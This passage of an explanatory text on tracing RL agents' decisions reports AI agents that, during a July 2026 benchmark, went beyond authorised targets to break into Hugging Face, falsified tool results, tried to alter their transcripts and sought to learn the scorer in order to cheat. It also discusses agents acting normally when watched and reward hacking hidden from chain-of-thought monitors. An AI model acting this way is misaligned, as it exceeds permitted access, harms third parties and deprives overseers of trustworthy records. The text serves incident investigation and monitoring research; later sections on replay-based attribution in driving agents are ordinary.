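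Developers could also work up to more capable agents in stages, checking each new agent carefully and then using it as the baseline for the next. Each comparison would cover a smaller difference in ability, but any fault they missed at one stage would become part of the baseline for all later ones.

Any baseline becomes less reliable if training rewards the agent for passing the test. Pan and colleagues point out that a detector used in training must withstand an agent optimised against it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) predicts that reward hacking will become much harder to deal with as policies develop *situational awareness*, which includes knowledge of how people supervise them. An agent with this knowledge could act like the trusted policy whenever people were checking, so a log from those periods would contain no abnormal behaviour to detect.

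## Reading the logs of language-model agents: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model is the policy. The state is all the text the agent has received and written so far, and an action is the text it writes next. That text may be a message or a *tool call*, an instruction that another program carries out. Developers train the model to predict text, then train it on tasks with rewards, so reinforcement learning shapes part of its behaviour.

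The log of one run is usually called a *transcript*. It is already in words, so it needs no captioner, and it often includes a *chain of thought*, the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. The chain of thought can look like the agent's own explanation of its action, but it is not post-hoc, because the agent writes it itself and does so beforehand. It is also an output of the policy, and like any other explanation, it can be plausible without being faithful.

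### The incident and the two reports

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when agents it had meant to keep apart began communicating through an unapproved message board. They gained access to the internet and broke into some of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were running under reduced safeguards, and an internal research model carried out most of the activity. About 5 per cent of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

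OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which presents what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI defined the period to study, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators took no payment, but they used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI had seen theirs and drew on it. Agreement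 between the two reports is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

### Which records they had

The first source was a copy of the message board with 1,200,597 entries. Most were fragments of files, because agents had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. The investigators sorted the entries with regular expressions (rules for matching patterns in text) and then reassembled the files.

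| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Fragments of files | 1,048,169, making up 5,855 files |
| Information and ideas | 37,597 |
| Questions and requests | 19,327 |
| Results | 6,753 |
| Coordination | 3,854 |
| Automated logs | 3,146 |
| Uncategorised | 81,751 |

The widely quoted figure of over 70,000 messages and files comes from this count. Wijk and colleagues count about 63,000 messages, but this seems to leave out the coordination messages and automated logs. With those included, the table has 70,677 messages and 5,855 files, so "over 70,000" is correct with or without the files.

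The second source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, with the agents' original chains of thought. The investigators began with about 285, which OpenAI had compiled by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a selection can help reconstruct an attack, but it cannot show what share of the agents joined, because it tends to leave out those that didn't.

To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and traced a quarter of them. It then supplied all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that matched a simple text search for the board. When the investigators repeated their test on this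 larger set, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had posted them, and nearly all the others to a likely author. They concluded that the agents in the set had written well over 95 per cent of the messages. With one of the 100 messages untraced, the true share could be slightly below 95 per cent, but the set was clearly close to complete.

However, it was complete only for agents that had used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators had no transcripts from those that never found the board. They could study why agents on the board joined the attack, but not how those agents differed from the rest. OpenAI, which had the other runs, found that agents were more likely to use the board when allowed to reason for longer.

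Agents had falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler cases. Earlier sections assumed that a behaviour log records what happened. When agents can interfere with their own logs, investigators need to check that assumption first, ideally against a record that the agents cannot reach.

### How language models did the reading

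Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They ran twelve *sweeps* over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or helping other agents. The model read each transcript in sections. For every relevant entry, it wrote an explanation, chose a subcategory and rated the entry's importance from 1 to 5. Another copy of the model then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, looked up some of the surrounding text and wrote a report. The reports came to well over a thousand pages. The investigators read parts of them and checked selected passages by hand.

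The figure of roughly 700 participants came from one of the sweeps, which counted agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly intended to help the attack, such as searching for exposed login details. Some of the 700 may have taken part only briefly.

Wijk and colleagues do not give an error rate for this sweep, but it is easy to work out how much errors would matter. Suppose it caught a share $h$ of the real participants and wrongly flagged a share $f$ of the others. If $x$ of the 1,200 agents really took part, then

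$$700 = h\,x + f\,(1200 - x).$$

With $h = 0.95$ and $f = 0.1$, $x$ is about 680. If the sweep caught every participant but also flagged a fifth of the others, $x$ is 575. If it missed a fifth of the participants and flagged 5 per cent of the others, $x$ is about 850. Under all three assumptions, hundreds of agents took part, so the main claim does not depend on the sweep being very accurate.

Smaller counts are much more fragile. The investigators found errors in several of their other results:

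| What they looked for | Result | Known error |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that considered alerting a human | 10 flagged | Only 3 to 6 were real |
| Transcripts with falsified tool results | At least 96 | The sweep missed several known cases |
| Agents interested in altering their transcripts | At least 20% | Earlier estimates with looser criteria gave about 50% |
| Authors of 15 messages about the attack, in the first set | 3 found | OpenAI found 6 with a more detailed search |
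| The time of each action | Median error of 12 seconds | The worst error was about nine hours |

The first row suggests that between 30 and 60 per cent of the flags in that sweep were correct. Incorrect flags are fairly easy to find, because someone can read ten flagged passages. Finding what a sweep missed is much harder, because it requires reading transcripts in which the model flagged nothing. An earlier sweep for deception missed the falsified tool results, and the investigators discovered them only after a follow-up.

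GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries were also often biased towards the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second copy of the model review the case, and its review suggested that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change. A reader that takes an agent's reasons at face value will tend to explain the agent's behaviour charitably, as GPT-4 did when it mistook searchers for rescuers.

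A more awkward problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. Repeating a few sweeps with another developer's model would have been a useful check, although two models can share blind spots.

Other investigators can use existing tools for some of this work. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, uses language models to summarise, search and group transcripts. Inspect Scout, from Meridian Labs, works with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for evaluating models. Scout runs *scanners* over transcripts, and a scanner can be a question for a language model or a simple text pattern. These tools save a lot of work, but a scanner's accuracy depends on the question and the transcripts, so a scanner that is accurate for one kind of behaviour may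 not be accurate for another. The only reliable way to measure accuracy is to have people label a random sample, including transcripts that the scanner did not flag.

### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that decides whether an agent has completed its task. The obvious alternative explanation is that the attack was meant to steal answers.

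ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way. Agents on the board had worked out how to produce correct answers anyway, but they had read the paper about the benchmark and expected the scorer to check how they had got those answers. They therefore thought an answer would be useless unless they could also fool the scorer, which would explain their interest in it. OpenAI's version did not include this check, so they could have just submitted their answers.

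The most direct evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read the agents' transcripts and labelled every reason each agent gave for joining, which could be more than one.

| Reason in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
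| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures do not separate the two main explanations very well, because at least 86 of the 100 agents had both of the top two labels (97 + 89 − 100 = 86). The model also chose a main motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. This is better evidence, but the investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail, and they note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want an earlier attempt's record either to copy the solution or to see how the scorer had treated it. For example, the agent that became a leading coordinator of the attack wrote that it "Could retrieve prior agents' hidden logs for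 exact task", which fits either purpose.

The agents' behaviour before the attack supports the scorer explanation without relying on these labels. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, joint projects to make cheating look legitimate probably accounted for most of the board's activity. OpenAI also found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that no model had ever solved, which made up only 22 per cent of the benchmark. Agents with such tasks would have had less reason to expect that Hugging Face held a solution, and many had already concluded that their task was impossible.

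Two findings would count against the explanation. If most agents searched the stolen data for their own task first and stopped once they found a solution, they were probably looking for answers. One could check this by listing the first few files each agent opened. A stronger test would be to rerun the evaluation in a sealed environment and tell the agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the answer. They could already produce answers, so if they still tried to break in, interest in the scorer could not have been the main cause.

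The investigators could not try this on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They could have tried it on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that would have shown much less about the other 95 per cent of the agents.

A third explanation is that agents joined because others were joining. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already on the board quickly took part. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents, and one agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This motive looks minor in the labels, but an agent could be following the others without writing that it was. Such an agent would probably have joined any large project on the board, even one unrelated to the scorer. The existing data could partially test this by comparing agents with similar tasks to see whether those that had just read more messages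 about the attack were more likely to join.

### Where the reports differ

OpenAI describes the motive differently, reporting that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. Fortune (2026) similarly reported on 29 July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. In a summary of the joint investigation, Greenblatt (2026) states that the most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked, and lists finding solutions among the others.

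These accounts may partly describe different stages. The agent that founded the board first became interested in Hugging Face because of a dataset of earlier attempts at similar tasks, while the labels come from agents that joined two days later. The scorer explanation has better support for this later stage, because Wijk and colleagues describe their sample and give counts, while OpenAI gives no count of motives. But 89 agents were also labelled as looking for solutions or records, so the phrase "rather than stealing answer keys" overstates the contrast.

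The reports also seem inconsistent about the logs. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. These statements could both be true if the monitors use a different log from those transcripts, or if OpenAI was referring to training runs. Neither report explains the difference, and an investigator needs to know which record to trust.

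The two reports differ even on simple facts. In the joint report, the agent that found working Hugging Face login details posted two sets of them to the board. In OpenAI's report, it found 14 sets. The joint report relied on language models to compile many of its anecdotes, so this could be one of the errors it warns about.

The two investigations differed most in what they were meant to explain. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, although The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations into whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI did examine training, and reports that rewards had reinforced similar behaviour there. Testing that kind of claim requires training records.

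### Whether written reasoning shows the cause

The motive labels are all based on what the agents wrote, so they are only as reliable as the link between that writing and what the agents did.

The chains of thought were candid. Agents often acknowledged that the attack went beyond their task, then carried on. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A search for agents that manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer found no evidence of this. Even agents trying to alter their transcripts seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning. The agents therefore probably did not write it to make a good impression.

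Candid reasoning can still leave out a cause of the model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and compared the models' answers with and without them. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Someone who read only the chain of thought would usually have been wrong about why the model chose its answer.

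Other results are more encouraging. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, tested a language model as a monitor for reward hacking in coding tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of the hacks when it could read the chain of thought, and 60 per cent when it could read only the actions and outputs. But when the researchers penalised a model in training for reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model could learn to keep hacking without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

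These findings are compatible. A model can use a hint without working anything out, so the hint need not appear in its reasoning. A complicated hack takes several steps, and a model that has to plan them in writing will usually reveal the plan. The July attack lasted for days and needed a lot of planning, so the transcripts are probably a good guide to what the agents were trying to do at each step. They are a weaker guide to why an agent joined, because the example set by hundreds of others could have influenced it, as a hint can, without appearing in its reasoning.

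For the same reason, the absence of a thought from a chain of thought is weaker evidence than its presence. The sweeps found little reasoning about hiding from people, as opposed to automated checks. This is reassuring, but an agent could avoid attention out of habit without writing about it, and the sweeps could have missed passages that mention it.

Outsiders also have trouble checking how the investigators interpreted the reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 excerpts verbatim, so they had to paraphrase the rest. The agents wrote in a compressed style that is hard to follow even in the original. One considered withholding a method from the board "to avoid swarm and service patch". The investigators thought it might have been worried about people fixing the weakness, but could not be sure. A language model interpreted the agents' words and the investigators then interpreted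 the model's reports to count motives, and each step could have introduced errors.

One could test whether the reasoning about the scorer led an agent to join by taking the transcript from just before it joined, removing the sentences about the scorer and letting the model continue many times. If it joined as often as it did with those sentences left in, they were probably not what made it join. One could also run the test with the messages that showed other agents taking part removed. Either test would need a working copy of the model, run where it could not reach any real systems.

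A monitor can be useful without a complete explanation, because it only has to detect that something is wrong. OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim with hindsight and does not report how many false alarms the system would have raised over the same period. That number matters as much here as it does for numerical anomaly detectors.

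Chains of thought may also become less useful as models change. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the *monitorability* of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had decreased, meaning that the reasoning was a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour. Investigators of an incident involving such a model would have to rely more on tool calls and messages, and on experiments with the model. Developers could help by keeping a secure working copy of any model involved in an incident, so that investigators can test their explanations on it.

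## Tracing a driving decision to single bad experiences by exact replay

Leave-one-out retraining, which repeats the training without one experience, takes far too long for most agents. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that retraining a simulated humanoid robot once for each of its experiences would take about 462 days. An agent that keeps its action values in a table is much faster to retrain, because each update is one line of arithmetic and a computer can do hundreds of thousands of them in seconds.

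*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) uses such an agent to test whether decisions can be traced to *bad experiences*, the training steps associated with safety or task events, such as leaving the road. The agent drives in CARLA, an open-source city simulator (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017). It encodes each situation as seven features, and its table has an entry for every action in every encoded state.

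### Replaying one log in three ways

The researchers kept a log of the agent's training updates. To recompute the training, a program starts from the same table and goes through the log in the same order. Each record changes one entry by the Q-learning rule, written here with the reward split in two:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha_n\left(r + p + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right), \qquad \alpha_n = n^{-0.6}$$

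Here $p$ is the penalty for a bad event, which is 0 for an ordinary experience, and $r$ is the rest of the reward. The variable $n$ is the number of updates to that entry, up to and including the current one. If the episode ends at this step, there is no next state, so the term with $\gamma$ is zero.

The program replays the log in three versions:

- FULL makes every update as logged, which reproduces the trained agent exactly.
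- SKIP leaves out the updates from bad experiences.
- NEUTRALIZE makes those updates but sets $p$ to 0.

A small example shows why the last two can give different answers. Suppose an agent can choose between action A, worth 5, and action B, which it has tried twice. Both attempts at B ended the episode. The first earned a total reward of 10, and the second was a crash with a total reward of −100.

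The step size for the first attempt is 1, so B's value becomes 10. For the second attempt it is $2^{-0.6}$, or about 0.66, so the value becomes $10 + 0.66 \times (-100 - 10)$, which is about −62.6. If the crash is removed, the value stays at 10. If only the penalty is removed, the second attempt counts as a return of 0, and the value becomes $10 + 0.66 \times (0 - 10)$, or about 3.4.

| Version | Value of A | Value of B | Agent's choice |
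|---|---|---|---|
| All updates kept | 5 | −62.6 | A |
| Crash removed | 5 | 10 | B |
| Crash kept, penalty removed | 5 | 3.4 | A |

The crash therefore explains why the agent chooses A, but the size of the penalty does not. An attempt that ended with no reward would have been enough to make the agent avoid B. Someone who ran only the SKIP version might conclude that the agent avoids B because it was punished, and might then expect a smaller penalty to change its behaviour.

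The step sizes also affect how long a crash matters. With an ordinary average, where the step size is $1/n$, B would be worth −45 after the crash. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) showed in *Learning Rates for Q-learning* that with this step size, the learning time can grow exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is large when the agent looks far ahead. The time grows only polynomially if the step size is $1/n^\omega$ with $\omega$ between ½ and 1. Such step sizes give recent experiences more weight than a plain average does, and each later update to the same entry shrinks the effect of the crash. If the agent tried B again and earned 10 every time, B's value would rise above 5 after six more attempts. Single experiences therefore matter most in entries that training rarely updated.

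### Why brake and steer left?

When people ask why something happened, they often want to know why it happened instead of something else. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research from the social sciences, calls what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. A good answer depends on the foil. "Because the road was wet" may explain why a driver braked instead of accelerating, but not why she braked instead of shifting to a lower gear.

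An agent with a table of action values chooses A over B in state $s$ when the margin $Q(s,A) - Q(s,B)$ is positive. An experience therefore explains why the agent chose A rather than B if the margin turns negative without it. An experience that lowered both values equally would explain why the agent expected little from that state, but not why it preferred A.

Irfan and colleagues let the SKIP or NEUTRALIZE agent drive until it fails, then go back to a state shortly before the failure. They compare the failing agent's action there, the foil, with what the fully trained agent would have done. In the paper's example E, the trained agent would brake and steer left, with a margin of 6.14 over the foil. Skipping a single road departure, from episode 435, changes the margin to −1.49, and the agent switches to the foil. Removing only that departure's penalty leaves a margin of 0.48, so the agent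 still brakes and steers left.

The three margins separate the effect of the penalty from the rest of the experience. The margin rises by 1.97 (from −1.49 to 0.48) because the departure ended the episode and brought only its ordinary reward. The penalty adds another 5.66, about three quarters of the total change, but the agent would make the same choice without it, as in the small example. Halving the penalty for leaving the road would not change this decision.

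Irfan and colleagues report that the departure lowered the value of the failing action by 9.12, but the margin changes by only 7.63, and it is unclear why. Later updates to the same entry may have reduced the effect, or skipping the departure may also have changed the value of braking and steering left. A change to one entry can spread to others during replay because the update rule uses the highest value in the next state.

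*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) also answers questions about alternatives, but it refers to sources of reward instead of individual records. Its method trains additional models alongside the policy to learn how each source of reward affects the agent in different states. It could explain that the agent is keeping away from the edge of the road, but it could not trace that behavior to episode 435. The general answer would probably help most users more, but the specific record is more useful to a developer, who can check whether the log entry is correct.

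### Removing all the bad experiences

On the full driving task, the FULL agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 test starts, while the SKIP and NEUTRALIZE agents reached it from none. Zero successes in 40 starts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9 per cent, so the difference is far too large to be due to the choice of starts. However, the researchers trained each stage only once, so the results don't show how much success would vary between training runs.

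The agent learned through a *curriculum*, a series of tasks that prepares it for the full one. Removing the bad experiences had a clear overall effect in only three of the six stages and made little difference in the others. In those others, the agent may have been able to learn the task from ordinary rewards alone, or, if each stage began with the table from the one before, the table may already have contained the relevant lessons. Replaying a single stage cannot distinguish between these explanations. For the full task, the comparison covers only the last 1,200 episodes.

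Removing the bad experiences is also a large change, because they make up between 14 and 32 per cent of the updates in a stage. Irfan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove an equal number of ordinary updates for comparison. An agent that lost that many ordinary updates might also drive badly, so part of the effect may come from how many updates they removed rather than from what the experiences contained.

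SKIP has a further problem, which the researchers observed in CliffWalking, one of six small textbook problems they use to illustrate the method. An agent has to cross a grid without stepping off a cliff. In the usual version, the agent loses a point for every step, so a table that starts at 0 is too optimistic about actions the agent has not tried. If SKIP removes every fall, stepping off the cliff keeps its starting value and can look better than any safe route. The agent then fails partly because of the starting value, and with a low enough one it might have avoided the cliff without learning anything about it.

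NEUTRALIZE keeps every update, so its result is less open to both objections and is better evidence that the penalties mattered on the full task. An agent trained without penalties still learns what else happened at each bad event, but it may come to prefer an action the penalties would have discouraged if the ordinary reward was high enough.

### Tracing 47 decisions

Irfan and colleagues then examined 47 decisions made shortly before the SKIP or NEUTRALIZE agent failed. In 46 of them, removing or neutralising a small group of bad experiences made the trained agent choose the failing policy's action. In 25 of the decisions, removing or neutralising a single experience was enough.

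The 46 out of 47 is less surprising than it looks. At each of these decisions, the agent trained without the bad experiences, or without their penalties, had chosen a different action from the trained agent. Applying the same change to all the bad experiences would therefore switch the trained agent's choice by definition, because the researchers had made the failing policy this way. The analysis adds that, for this agent, changing a few experiences was usually enough. The lesson behind a choice could instead have been spread over hundreds of departures and collisions, so that no small group made a difference.

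Some decisions also depended on ordinary experiences. In a control that removed these instead of bad ones, the choice changed in 6 of 26 decisions, much less often than with bad experiences but too often to ignore. For those six, an explanation that mentioned only the bad experiences would be true but incomplete.

Some groups may also be small because the choices were easy to change. In one set of test drives, the median gap between the two highest action values was only 0.009, so a slight change to the table could often switch the agent's preference. Example E, with a margin of 6.14, was not a near tie, but four of the 47 decisions were exact ties, which the agent settled by the order of the actions in its list. In five, training had never updated the value of the chosen action, so a better explanation than past success would be that the agent had learned something bad about the alternative.

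Rarely updated entries are expected here because the explained states lie on the failing policy's route, where the trained agent seldom went. The analysis therefore mostly covers what the trained agent would do in trouble, and says much less about its normal driving. These states are a sensible place to look for lessons from accidents, but they are also where a single experience has the most influence. Repeating the analysis on ordinary stretches of road, where the table has had many more updates, would show whether the groups stay so small.

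### Letting the trained agent take over

Changing a choice does not necessarily change the outcome. To test whether it did, the researchers let the failing policy drive up to the explained decision and then handed control to the trained agent. They repeated each drive with a table rebuilt by replaying training without the experiences that explained the decision. One of the ten drives went differently before the handover, so they excluded it.

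The trained agent reached the goal in three of the nine remaining cases. In the other six, it took control one to four steps before the car left the road, which was too late to recover. Without the explaining experiences, it failed in all nine cases, with the same kind of event and after the same number of steps as the failing policy.

The edited agent repeated the failing policy's drive closely in all nine cases, which suggests that the simulator adds little randomness. Three successes against none are therefore stronger evidence than they would be if results varied randomly from run to run, and the explaining experiences probably caused those three successes. But the excluded drive shows that the simulator is not perfectly repeatable, so it would have been worth running each case several times. The starting points were also not held out for testing, and nine cases are too few to estimate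 how often such experiences determine whether a drive succeeds.

The six failures show a limit of explaining one action at a time. The explanation of the last-second choice may be correct, but an accident investigator would want to know about an earlier decision, when the car could still have stayed on the road. The investigator could use replay for this too, by working backwards from the failure to the last state from which the trained agent can recover and explaining the agent's choice there.

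### What carries over to other agents

Few driving agents use a table. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed about 100 studies that used CARLA and found that more than 80 per cent relied on model-free methods, which learn without building a model of the environment. Q-learning with a table is also model-free, but the methods the review names as typical, such as PPO and a deep version of Q-learning, use neural networks. Training runs can also be far larger than the one in the D'BEAST log for the full task, which has 344,627 updates. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a neural network with PPO on 300 million samples from CARLA.

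A table stores values for each state separately, even when the states are similar. Suppose the car leaves the road on a bend at 40 km/h, and the encoding puts 45 km/h in a different state. The entry for 45 km/h does not change unless one state leads to the other. This makes it easy to trace a decision to a few records, but it also means the agent has to learn the same lesson again in each similar state. The seven features also sometimes give physically different situations the same code, so leaving the road on one bend may explain a choice on a different bend.

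A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so each record can affect the agent's choices everywhere, to a degree that depends on the training method. In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained to predict action values, as in deep Q-learning, behaved rather like lookup tables, because an update in one state had little effect on others. Updates had large effects on the policy in other states when networks were trained with policy gradient methods, such as PPO. Explaining a decision by single records may therefore be more realistic for deep Q-learning than for PPO.

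Even in value-based networks, weak effects can change decisions. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) observed in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that a handful of updates changed the preferred action in a large fraction of states. According to *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024), such changes also occur in states outside the batch used for the update. If many choices are as close as those of the D'BEAST agent, removing almost any record from a network's training could switch some of them. A switched choice would then be poor evidence that the record had taught the agent anything about that situation.

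Some faults also come from rewarded experiences rather than bad ones. Jaeger and colleagues describe a driving agent that earned a reward at every moment for keeping to the right speed, which at a red light is zero. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and the agent sometimes learned to wait at a green light for the next red one. It did so because waiting had been rewarded, so an analysis limited to penalties could easily miss the cause. If the agent used a table, exact replay could test this cause in the same way, by removing the rewarded stops at red lights from the log.

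Replay is also limited by the fixed log, even with a table. Without the crash in the small example, B is worth 10 and the agent prefers it. If the agent had actually trained without the crash, it would have kept choosing B and might have crashed on the next attempt. The log contains no further attempts at B, so replay leaves its value at 10. In the D'BEAST agent's training, a teacher could also intervene, and would have done so at different moments if the agent had driven differently. Rege (2026) proves in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that replay cannot in general show what an agent would have learned from the new data it would have gathered.

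Bad experiences matter particularly because they discourage the agent from gathering more data about the same action. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, calls the resulting bias the *hot stove effect*. Learners correct overestimates by trying the option again, but they tend to avoid options they underrate and so remain wrong about them. In one of Denrell's examples, learners sample an option twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative. About 59 per cent of them end up with a negative estimate, although the option is worth 0 on average. A single road departure could similarly have kept the driving agent from finding out that an action was usually safe. Replay can show that the departure led the agent to avoid the action, but not whether the agent was right to avoid it.

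Irfan and colleagues suggest using their results as an exact reference for methods that only estimate influence, which could be the most useful application of the work. Researchers could calculate influence scores for the D'BEAST log and check whether the highest-scoring experiences are the ones whose removal changes the decision. A method that did badly on a tabular agent would be hard to trust anywhere else, though one that did well might still fail on a neural network.

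## Tracing decisions to stored trajectories and experiences

Exact replay works well for a table of action values, but removing a neural network's training records one at a time is rarely practical. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) explain agents trained offline by removing training records in groups.

The researchers want to find the smallest set of trajectories whose absence would change the agent's action in a given state. Even 60 trajectories have more than a billion billion subsets, so the researchers cluster similar trajectories and remove one cluster at a time.

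If an agent walks around a wall and reaches a goal 15 steps later, the whole trajectory shows that the route is worth taking, but no single step does. *TREX* (2026), a paper on trajectory explanations for agents with several objectives, similarly argues that an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of past experiences. Grouping experiences into trajectories also helps with repeated experiences, whose influence leave-one-out can miss.

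### From a data set to a responsible cluster

The method first turns each trajectory into a vector called an *embedding*, as SySLLM does with its candidate summaries. A sequence encoder, a neural network that processes items in order, produces a vector for every observation, action and reward. The embedding is the average of these vectors, of which a 20-step trajectory has 60. The X-means algorithm then groups the embeddings into clusters and determines how many clusters to use.

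The researchers also need to measure how much the data changes when they remove a cluster. They represent a whole data set by adding up its trajectory embeddings $t_j$, dividing by a constant $M$, and applying a softmax, which produces positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j t_j, \qquad \bar d_k = \frac{\exp(s_k/T)}{\sum_l \exp(s_l/T)}$$

Here $s_k$ is the $k$-th number in $s$, and the temperature $T$ controls how evenly the result is spread.

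The most compute-intensive step is training a new agent for each cluster, using all the data except that cluster. The algorithm, starting weights and settings stay the same. The resulting *explanation policies* $\pi_j$ show what the agent might have done without each cluster.

To explain an action in state $s$, the method finds the explanation policies whose actions differ most from the original. If several tie, it chooses the one whose training data differs least from the full data set:

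$$K = \arg\max_j\, d\big(\pi_{\text{orig}}(s), \pi_j(s)\big), \qquad c = \arg\min_{k \in K} W\big(\bar d_{\text{orig}}, \bar d_k\big)$$

Here $d$ is a distance between actions, $K$ is the set of tied clusters, and $c$ is the cluster that explains the action. $W$ is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much weight must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Suppose the original agent goes right, while the agent trained without cluster 1 and the agent trained without cluster 3 both go up. If removing cluster 1 changes the data by 0.20 and removing cluster 3 changes it by 0.05, the method attributes the move to cluster 3.

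As the paper states it, this rule always selects a cluster, even if no removal changes the action. In that case all the clusters tie at a distance of zero, and the rule selects the one whose removal changed the data least. The rule should allow for the possibility that no single cluster was responsible, since two clusters might train the agent to take the same action.

### One move in a grid

The researchers tested the method mainly in three environments. In a grid world, the agent has to reach a goal and avoid lava. In the Atari game Seaquest, it steers a submarine that shoots enemies and has to surface for oxygen. In HalfCheetah, it makes a simulated two-legged robot run.

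| Environment | Recorded trajectories | What the method clusters | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 60 | Whole trajectories | 10 |
| Seaquest | 717 | Segments of 30 steps | 8 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | Segments of 25 steps | 10 |

In the main grid example, the agent is in cell (1, 1) and moves right. The paper shows three trajectories from the attributed cluster, only one of which passes through that cell. Distant trajectories can still matter because they affect how much reward the agent expects from the cells it could move to next.

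Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, repeated the experiment and found that without the attributed cluster, all four actions in this cell looked equally good. The agent therefore went right because of the cluster, but the explanation policy's alternative action resulted only from how it broke the tie.

The three trajectories shown are weaker evidence than the cluster they come from. The method removes the whole cluster, then picks the three members that best match the situation. It doesn't test whether removing only those three would change the action.

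Such examples can still make an action easier to understand. In HalfCheetah, an action consists of six joint torques, which mean little to most people. The method attributed one such action to recorded runs in which the robot was getting up from the floor.

### Did the missing data change the action?

Deshmukh and colleagues measured how often each explanation policy chose a different action from the original agent, that policy's expected return from the start, and the difference between the original agent's value estimates for the two actions. The table shows some of the results for Seaquest, with clusters ordered by data distance (scaled so that the largest is 1).

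| Cluster removed | Expected return from the start | Different action | Data distance | Share of decisions attributed to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 87.3 | 92.5% | 0.20 | 31.5% |
| 7 | 89.2 | 92.5% | 0.31 | 25.8% |
| 0 | 50.9 | 92.5% | 0.48 | 11.3% |
| 4 | 58.2 | 89.9% | 0.55 | 9.7% |
| 6 | 70.9 | 92.4% | 0.70 | 9.7% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 94.0% | 0.90 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 57.6 | 89.8% | 0.95 | 4.8% |
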